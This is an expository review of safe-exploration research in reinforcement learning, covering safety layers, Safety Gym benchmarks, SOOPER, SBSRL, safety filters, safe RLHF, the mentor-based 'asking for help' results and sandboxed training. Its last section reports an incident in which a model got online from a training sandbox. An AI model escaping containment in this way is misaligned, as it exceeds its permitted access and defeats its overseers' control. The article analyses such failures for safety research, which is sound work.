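Dalal and colleagues do not prove that the real signal will stay within its limit. Their formula also assumes that at most one limit matters at a time. In a corner, a correction away from one wall could push the agent into the other. The assumption caused no trouble in their tasks, and they suggest treating the distance to the nearest wall as a single signal.

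A more serious restriction is that the layer looks only one step ahead, so the agent must be able to avoid any danger within one or a few steps. Suppose a spaceship approaches a wall at 0.1 units per step and its engine can reduce the speed by 0.02 per step. The ship will travel another 0.2 units before it stops, so a layer that starts correcting 0.05 units from the wall, as in the spaceship tasks, will act too late. Dalal and colleagues argue that enough slack in the limit solves this for cooling systems and robot arms, but they acknowledge that staying within the limit may be intractable in environments where actions have long-term effects.

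The safety layer also learned partly from the events it was meant to prevent. For each task, Dalal and colleagues trained it on 1,000 episodes of random actions, which ended early if the agent crossed a boundary. They answer that real plants often have logs of past operation, and that a conservative fallback policy usually takes over at a cautious limit, well before any damage. An early ending in the simulation represents such a takeover. This is reasonable for a cooling plant, but it means that the fallback policy, not the layer, keeps the plant safe during data collection. Logs may also be less useful than random actions. When Dalal and colleagues held one random action fixed throughout each episode, the network predicted the signal more accurately but the safety layer worked less well. Logs from a plant that operators run steadily could have the same weakness.

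This method is still in use. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same linear model and random-action training. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, address the method's short-sightedness. They train several networks to predict whether a four-legged robot will get through a set number of future steps without failing, and give more weight to the pessimistic predictions. A formula with one constraint then makes the smallest correction to the robot's action that stops the predicted safety from falling too fast. In simulation, this made failures rarer under pushes, noisy commands and changes of terrain, but did not eliminate them. Predictions over a longer horizon catch more of the failures that build up slowly, but they are harder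 to learn and can make the robot too cautious. The networks also need many examples of failure, which are easy to collect only in a simulator.

### Safety Gym and limits on average cost

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym because researchers had been testing their methods on different tasks, which made the results hard to compare. Its 18 constrained environments combine three simulated robots (a point, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged "Doggo"), three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing the right button and pushing a box) and two densities of hazards. The layout changes with every episode, so an agent cannot memorize a safe route. The experiments set a limit of 25 steps with unsafe contact per 1,000-step episode, on average.

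The costs stay separate from the reward, as in any constrained MDP. Ray and colleagues give two reasons for this besides the difficulty of guessing the right penalty. First, a penalty that produces safe behaviour at the end of training does not make the agent safe before then. Second, a cost function can be reused across tasks, since a cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for another. Someone still has to write the cost function correctly, and whether people can do so is disputed.

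They compared two standard algorithms that ignore costs, PPO and TRPO, with three that take costs into account. The "Lagrangian" versions of PPO and TRPO subtract a penalty for cost, which they raise while the average cost is above the limit and lower while it is below. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) makes small changes to the policy and calculates the penalty from scratch for each one. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, with three training runs in each, scaled so that PPO scores 1. Excess cost is the amount by which the final policy exceeds the limit, and the cost rate includes every unsafe step during training.

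| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian algorithms ended close to the limit but lost two thirds or more of the return. With the Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian's return was zero. CPO kept most of the return but stayed far above the limit, although its developers had reported the opposite ranking on easier tasks. These baselines date from 2019 and were tuned by hand, and newer algorithms do much better on some of the same tasks. The results still show why a constraint on the final policy is not enough for safe exploration. During training, PPO-Lagrangian took about a quarter as many unsafe steps as an agent trained without a constraint. Ray and colleagues explain that standard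 algorithms with no model of the environment and no store of past experience must keep having accidents to learn about them.

Even perfect compliance with the limit would have allowed many accidents. A limit of 25 per 1,000 steps allows unsafe contact on 2.5% of steps, or 250,000 of the 10 million steps that the point and car robots trained for. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy could also meet it with no unsafe steps in 39 episodes and 1,000 in the fortieth. Dalal and colleagues' limit applies to the signal at every step. Limits on average cost suit harm that adds up gradually, such as wear or light knocks, while preventing a catastrophe calls for a limit at every step.

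### SOOPER: exploring until the budget is at risk

By 2026, researchers could keep average costs within a limit throughout training on quite complex machines, provided they started with a safe policy. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) obtain this safe policy from a simulator or recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, explores with a second policy and switches to the safe policy when further exploration risks exceeding the cost budget $d$.

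SOOPER learns a model of how the machine responds, along with an estimate of the model's uncertainty for each state and action. From these it calculates $Q(s,a)$, the expected cost of taking action $a$ and leaving everything after that to the fallback policy. It adds a penalty for uncertainty at each step, so that $Q$ errs on the high side. At step $t$, the exploring policy's action goes ahead only if

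$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t) < d ,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, an action goes ahead if its discounted future cost is 5. If that cost is 7, the fallback policy chooses the action instead.

The exploring policy trains inside the learned model, where crashes do no harm. A simulated run ends wherever the fallback policy would step in, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that the fallback policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to earn more than the fallback policy would, without triggering it. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states and actions. The data from those visits reduce the uncertainty, which lowers $Q$ and allows more actions. SOOPER pursues reward from the first episode, whereas SafeOpt-style methods often start with a phase that only enlarges the safe set.

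Wendl and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also proved that the total reward lost, compared with always using the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proofs assume Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants and a known limit on the RKHS norm of the machine's dynamics, the same quantity that engineers cannot calculate for SafeOpt. From every state, the fallback policy's expected cost must also be no higher than that of the best safe policy. This condition is demanding because a policy that drives slowly and safely from the starting line might still fail to recover from a skid.

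In the experiments, Wendl and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks and used the disagreement between them to measure uncertainty. They trained fallback policies for five simulated tasks under deliberately inaccurate physics, then continued learning under the true physics. SOOPER's average cost, estimated from 128 runs at a time, never exceeded the budget. They then trained a real remote-controlled race car, which takes 60 commands a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, the car ended with about twice the fallback policy's reward, and its average cost stayed within the budget. The cost of hitting a tyre equalled the car's kinetic energy at impact, so the car could touch one gently without exceeding the budget.

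The quality of the fallback policy also affects how fast the agent learns. In one simulated task, Wendl and colleagues substituted a hand-written policy that only braked. The agent stayed within its budget but learned more slowly, because braking did not guide it toward the reward.

### SBSRL: one policy, many possible machines

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a group that includes several of SOOPER's developers, argue that uncertainty penalties are often too cautious and exploration bonuses hard to tune. Their algorithm, SBSRL, instead draws $M$ different models of the machine, $f^1, \dots, f^M$, and accepts a policy π only if its expected cost is low enough in all of them:

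$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta \quad \text{for } m = 1, \dots, M .$$

Suppose that the limit $d$ is 15, the safety margin Δ is 1, and five models predict costs of 6, 9, 11, 12 and 14.5. SBSRL rejects the policy because the last cost is above 14, the limit minus the margin, even though the average is 10.5. The proof relies on the idea that, among enough random models, at least one will be very close to the real machine. A policy that is safe in all the models is safe in that one, and the margin Δ covers the remaining difference. As data come in, SBSRL adjusts the models to keep them within the current confidence intervals.

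Exploration is also a constraint, requiring the policy to pass through at least a set amount of uncertainty in each episode. If the policy with the highest reward already does so, the constraint changes nothing. Exploration stops once no safe policy can meet the constraint, because too little is left to learn.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, SBSRL keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode. It also ends after finitely many episodes with a policy within ε of the best one connected to the starting set by a continuous path of safe policies. Like SafeOpt, it cannot reach a better policy if every path to it passes through unsafe policies. The assumptions again include Gaussian noise, a known norm limit $B$ and at least one policy that is safe in every model initially considered possible.

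The required number of models is where theory and practice part. For a machine with $n$ state variables, the proof needs

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\!\big(1 - e^{-n(B^2/2 + \phi)}\big)},$$

where φ is a positive number that increases as the required closeness becomes stricter. With four state variables, $B$ = 3 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 300 million models even if φ is zero. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their Gaussian process experiments and 5 with neural networks. They call the formula a conservative worst-case bound, and say plainly that the neural network version "does not inherit the GP theorems."

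The small numbers still worked well. On two simulated balancing tasks, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it on both. Vignola and colleagues also trained the race car, starting from 25,000 recorded transitions and continuing for 75 episodes, with three repetitions. The reward rose, and the cost stayed within a limit of 15, set to allow light contact with the tyres. On five simulated tasks with 25 runs each, they compared SBSRL with SOOPER and with an algorithm that has no safety mechanism. SBSRL stayed within the limits throughout and received more reward than the safe baselines.

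The guarantees of SOOPER and SBSRL limit the expected cost, not the cost of each episode. Both methods also divide learning into episodes, so someone has to put the car back at the start each time. Both papers list learning without resets and limits on particular states as open problems.

### Does a safety filter lower the best achievable performance?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) requires the probability of failure to be zero. It uses a safety filter, a program that checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones. The safety layer is a simple example of such a filter. A designer can treat such a correction as part of the policy or part of the environment, a choice that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) examines. Oh and colleagues make the filter part of the environment.

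An agent that takes no account of its filter may repeatedly propose blocked actions, making the machine jerk back and forth between the two controllers. But Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter does not limit what an agent can achieve in the long run, contrary to what many researchers had thought. A perfect filter leaves an action alone if it is certain to keep the system in $\Omega^*$, the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. Otherwise, it substitutes an action that is certain to do so.

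During training, the agent observes the results of the filtered actions. Every safe action is still available to it, and every unsafe proposal has the effect of some safe action. The best policy in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, therefore achieves the same return as the best policy that never fails. An agent that starts in $\Omega^*$ never leaves it, and a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges in the filtered environment.

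A filter that also blocks some safe actions has no such guarantee. If it keeps a robot off a narrow but safe path, the robot will keep taking a longer route however much it learns. The theorem also covers only the final result, not how long learning takes.

Nobody can compute a perfect filter for most machines, because the exact method handles only about six continuous state variables. The robots in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, have more than 40 observations. Oh and colleagues therefore trained approximate filters in a simulator and tested two kinds on two tasks with the car robot, using five runs each. One kind used a neural network to rate whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than CPO or an unfiltered agent had. The other kind simulated each proposed action, followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then come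 to a safe stop. It had no violations, and with either filter the agent's final return was at least as high as that of the unfiltered agent and CPO.

The second filter has to simulate the future before every action. It also requires that the system can stop safely, which is true of a car in an empty arena but not of an aircraft. The tests took place entirely in simulation. On a real road, the filter's forecasts would be only as accurate as the simulator's model of the tyres, the brakes and the other drivers.

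## Safe exploration as an AI safety problem, from 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Engineers who build robots or run power plants can usually say what counts as harm, such as a fall, a collision or a temperature above a limit. The six researchers, from Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, expected harm to become harder to define as AI systems took on more varied work with less supervision.

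"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sorts accidents by cause. In the first group, the designer chose the wrong objective, so a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because nobody penalized that. In the second, the objective is right but impractical to check often. In the third, the objective is right and the system would act well if its beliefs were perfect, but it does harm because it has not learned enough. Safe exploration belongs to the third group. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues wanted to rule out exploratory actions with "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration." This definition is looser than a ban on all violations, because it weighs harm against what the agent learns.

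Many projects avoid the problem with a hard-coded safeguard. For example, a robot helicopter can have a fixed routine that takes over and makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Amodei and colleagues argued that nobody could list every possible failure of an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation.

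"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes six other approaches to safe exploration. Designers can change the agent's objective to give more weight to bad outcomes or to variance. They can let the agent learn from demonstrations, which reduces the need to explore, or let it explore in a simulator. In bounded exploration, the agent acts freely inside a region where even the worst action is known to be recoverable. Designers can also restrict the agent to actions from which a trusted policy could recover. Finally, the agent can check risky actions with a person, although it may need to take too many of them, or take them too fast, for anyone to judge.

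All six approaches still depend on a person or some part of the system being able to recognize danger. If the reward function omits a hazard, even a cautious agent has no reason to avoid it, and a robot trained in a simulator that doesn't model electricity can't learn there that outlets are dangerous.

### Do constraints only move the problem?

The main objection that AI safety researchers have raised to constrained MDPs is that people can make mistakes in the cost functions as well as in the reward function. Their central concern is alignment, the problem of making an agent behave as its user intends, and a reward function that looks right can produce behaviour that nobody wanted. On this view, constraints move the alignment problem to the cost functions without solving it.

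Ray and colleagues, including Amodei, replied that nobody has to write the cost functions by hand. Researchers already train reward functions on human judgments, and the same techniques can produce cost functions. Ray and colleagues also conjectured that separate cost functions, besides being reusable across tasks, would make people's requirements easier to learn, because an algorithm that exploits the structure of a problem usually needs less data. Their experiments do not test these claims, since Safety Gym's costs are exact and come with the environments. The reply shows that constraints are compatible with learning from people, but a learned cost function can still omit a hazard that never came up in the training data.

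Soon afterwards, the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah disagreed online about the field's aim. Hubinger distinguished exploration within an episode from exploration across episodes. A robot that opens cupboards to find the mop explores within an episode, because it uses the information before the episode ends. A robot that tries an unpromising way of mopping to improve its later policy explores across episodes, and usually gives up some reward to do so. Hubinger thought safe exploration research aims to reduce this loss. Hubinger saw constraints as mostly just another part of the objective, so that work on them belongs largely to the problem of specifying what people want. Hubinger also doubted that "preventing accidental mistakes", the usual description of the field, has one clear meaning.

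Shah answered that machine learning researchers already use "safe exploration" to mean preventing accidental mistakes, and that a second meaning would cause confusion. In the existing sense, an engineer outside the system decides what counts as a mistake. For example, an engineer who wants to train a self-driving car without any collisions knows what a collision is and can use that knowledge to guide the training. But Shah agreed with Hubinger that this definition does not make sense for very powerful AI systems, so their dispute was largely about terminology.

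### Learning the limits from human judgments

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) puts part of Ray and colleagues' proposal into practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people judge a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. The paper's method requires every policy that runs during training to be harmless enough on average, including the slightly altered policies that the algorithm runs only to find out which changes would help.

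Their algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters θ to increase

$$V_r(\theta) + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\big(V_{g_i}(\theta) - b_i\big),$$

where $V_r$ is the expected helpfulness, $V_{g_i}$ is the expected score on the $i$-th harmlessness requirement, $b_i$ is the lowest acceptable score and η is a small weight. As the margin $V_{g_i} - b_i$ approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, which pushes the policy away from the boundary. The algorithm also keeps each update small enough that no margin loses more than half its value.

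The algorithm never observes these scores, so it has to infer them from yes-or-no replies. Evaluators say whether an answer is harmless enough, and a formula converts the share of "yes" replies into a margin. The most common formula in this field converts 73% "yes" into a margin of about 1. To find a good direction for the update, the algorithm changes the parameters slightly at random and generates answers with the old and new parameters from the same random seed. Evaluators then compare these answers.

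Chen and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs meets all the requirements and the final policy is close to the best acceptable one. The proof assumes a known starting policy that meets every requirement by some margin, much like SafeOpt's seed set. It also requires that evaluators' answers follow the assumed formula and that known constants limit how sharply the policy responds to its parameters. Near the boundary, some change must improve all the nearly violated requirements at once.

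The number of human answers needed grows as $\varepsilon^{-8} + d^5\varepsilon^{-7}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed shortfall from the best policy and $d$ is the number of trainable parameters. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore multiplies the number by at least 128. Chen and colleagues stress that the leading term does not depend on $d$, but that term is the larger one only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/d^5$, which is $10^{-30}$ for a model with a million parameters.

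Their language model experiment trained eight parameters attached to a frozen model with about three billion. A program simulated the evaluators' answers using scores from two other models. Over 300 updates, the algorithm needed nearly 79 million simulated judgments of harmlessness, in addition to the comparisons. In three runs, no policy fell below the required score, and helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74. A standard method that adjusts its penalties during training reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies violated the requirement.

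This method does not require anyone to write a cost function, but the evaluators must still recognize harm. The requirement, like Safety Gym's cost limit, applies to an average, in this case over prompts, so a policy that meets it can still give some harmful answers.

### An agent that must try everything

Even if people could specify the objective perfectly, an agent that knows nothing about its environment would still have to find out which actions are fatal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that if such an agent meets even a very modest guarantee of success, it will be killed or incapacitated.

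They consider every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, including ones that change over time or never return to an earlier state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value $V$ of a policy is a weighted average of its future rewards. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment ν of this class,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1,}$$

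where $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before time $t$ and $V^*_\nu$ is the best value achievable from that point. This standard is so lenient that even an agent stuck in a trap can satisfy it.

The theorem also requires a "No Heaven" assumption that the agent's value in the real environment does not approach 1, which is the value of receiving near-perfect rewards forever. Under these conditions, with probability 1, every possible event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent no longer gets recurring, recognizable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because an agent that can act freely in the real world normally has some way to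 destroy itself.

The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it keeps getting chances to press a button but stops for good after ten presses. A second environment could be identical until the eleventh press, which brings maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both, so it never makes the eleventh press in the second either, and its value there stays well below the maximum. This contradicts the guarantee, which covers both environments. The agent must therefore press the button infinitely often, however bad the results have been. The same argument applies to any computable plan of any finite length. If some plan has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is below 1%.

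An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can always get a reward of 0.5. A second action either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever, and the agent initially considers these two possibilities equally likely. Trying the second action is worthwhile at the start. But if it still gives 0 at step 100, the chance that it will ever give 1 falls to 1 in 103, and another attempt has an expected value of at most 0.46. An agent that maximizes expected reward therefore stops trying the second action and never discovers the higher reward, even if it becomes available at step 101.

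The theorem gives no timescale, and it covers only agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. SafeOpt avoids the result by assuming a limit on how fast safety can change and by settling for the best option it can reach safely. Cohen and colleagues instead propose Mentee, an agent that leaves all exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to ask the mentor to act when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choice. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking falls to zero. However, Mentee is an idealized agent that keeps a probability for every computable environment, which no real computer could do.

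### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced this calculation with a measure of similarity. In each round $t$ the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let $\mu_t(x,y)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent never observes this number. The chance of getting through all $T$ rounds is the product of the probabilities, and the agent's regret is the gap between the mentor's chance and its own:

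$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The goal is for the total regret to approach zero as $T$ grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

An assumption called local generalization lets the agent reuse the mentor's advice. If the agent is in situation $x$ and takes the action that the mentor chose in another situation $x'$, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. This resembles the Lipschitz assumption in SafeOpt, but the agent does not need to know $L$.

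Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that similarity alone is not enough. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even with a perfect mentor. Suppose situations are random points on a line from 0 to 1, $L = 1$, and the line has 10,000 short sections, each with its own correct action. A wrong action has at most a 0.005% chance of causing a catastrophe. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 times learns the correct action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. It is wrong in about 450,000 rounds and has roughly a 0.001% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

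The positive result therefore requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of limited complexity, measured by a number $d$. Depending on the standard measure used, the situations may also have to be somewhat random, so that an adversary cannot choose each one exactly. With two possible actions, the algorithm works as follows.

1. It gives a weight to each policy the mentor might be following. At random times it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
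2. In other rounds it picks a policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action that policy proposes.
3. It finds the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor chose this action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help and records the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The weights keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the size of each one. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$.

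The 2025 sequel by Plaut and colleagues, which introduced the Heaven or Hell problem, extends the guarantee beyond avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in MDPs where some mistakes are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. Because the algorithm never observes the probabilities μ, its guarantee holds for every μ that satisfies local generalization, so the proof can use one that tracks whether the agent is drifting into worse states than the mentor would reach. If the total chance of this is small, the expected loss of reward is at most about $T$ times that chance. The reward lost relative to the mentor and the number of questions both grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so both become negligible per step in the long run.

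The share of steps on which the agent asks for help may fall very slowly. With $n = 10$ and all constant factors set to 1, the agent would ask about 530,000 times in the first million steps, and the share would fall to 1% only after $10^{44}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely better than constant supervision when $n$ is large, and suggest that an initial set of recorded data could help.

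The mentor's job is fairly simple. Whenever the agent asks, they show the action they would take. They don't have to explain it, estimate risks or watch the agent between questions, but they must answer before the agent has to act and follow one consistent policy. They must also be safe themselves, because the guarantee compares the agent only with the mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance may approach 5% too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

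The agent must recognize unfamiliar situations without error. Two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, look similar, but if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a good measure of similarity must place them far apart. Plaut and colleagues note that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs remains a major open problem.

### Training without the live internet

Developers of large AI models have so far relied more on containment than on any of these algorithms. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The models use a stored version of the web instead (Kitson, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, 2026). OpenAI said it did this because of the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure, according to IANS's *Rogue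 AI threat* (2026).

This combines two of the approaches that Amodei and colleagues described. The stored web is a simulator, in which a model can read pages but cannot change the real sites. The closed computing environment, or sandbox, is a form of bounded exploration. Unlike SafeOpt, which has to certify each option as safe, a sandbox permits any action inside it. Nobody has to list the harmful actions in advance, as long as none of them can affect anything outside.

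The restriction followed an incident in which a model got online from a training sandbox, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. Whether this was exploration depends on the definition. Reinforcement learning tries out varied behaviour and reinforces whatever scores well, so in a loose sense everything a model does in training is trial and error. In Hubinger's across-episode sense, going online would count only if it served to gather information for improving the policy later. If the model went online because this helped with its current task, it was pursuing reward, and under Amodei and colleagues' classification the problem would be a fault in the objective. Either way, it was an accident in training by the engineer's standard that Shah described.

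The distinction affects which remedies could work. A method such as SOOPER, which holds back actions with uncertain costs, would not stop a model that was confident about an action whose harm the cost function left out. A secure sandbox would stop it whatever the reason for the action. But containment protects the outside world only during training, and a model trained on a stored copy of the web may still meet situations on the live web that the copy did not contain. Plaut and colleagues similarly argue that sufficiently general agents trained in controlled laboratories will inevitably encounter something new once deployed.
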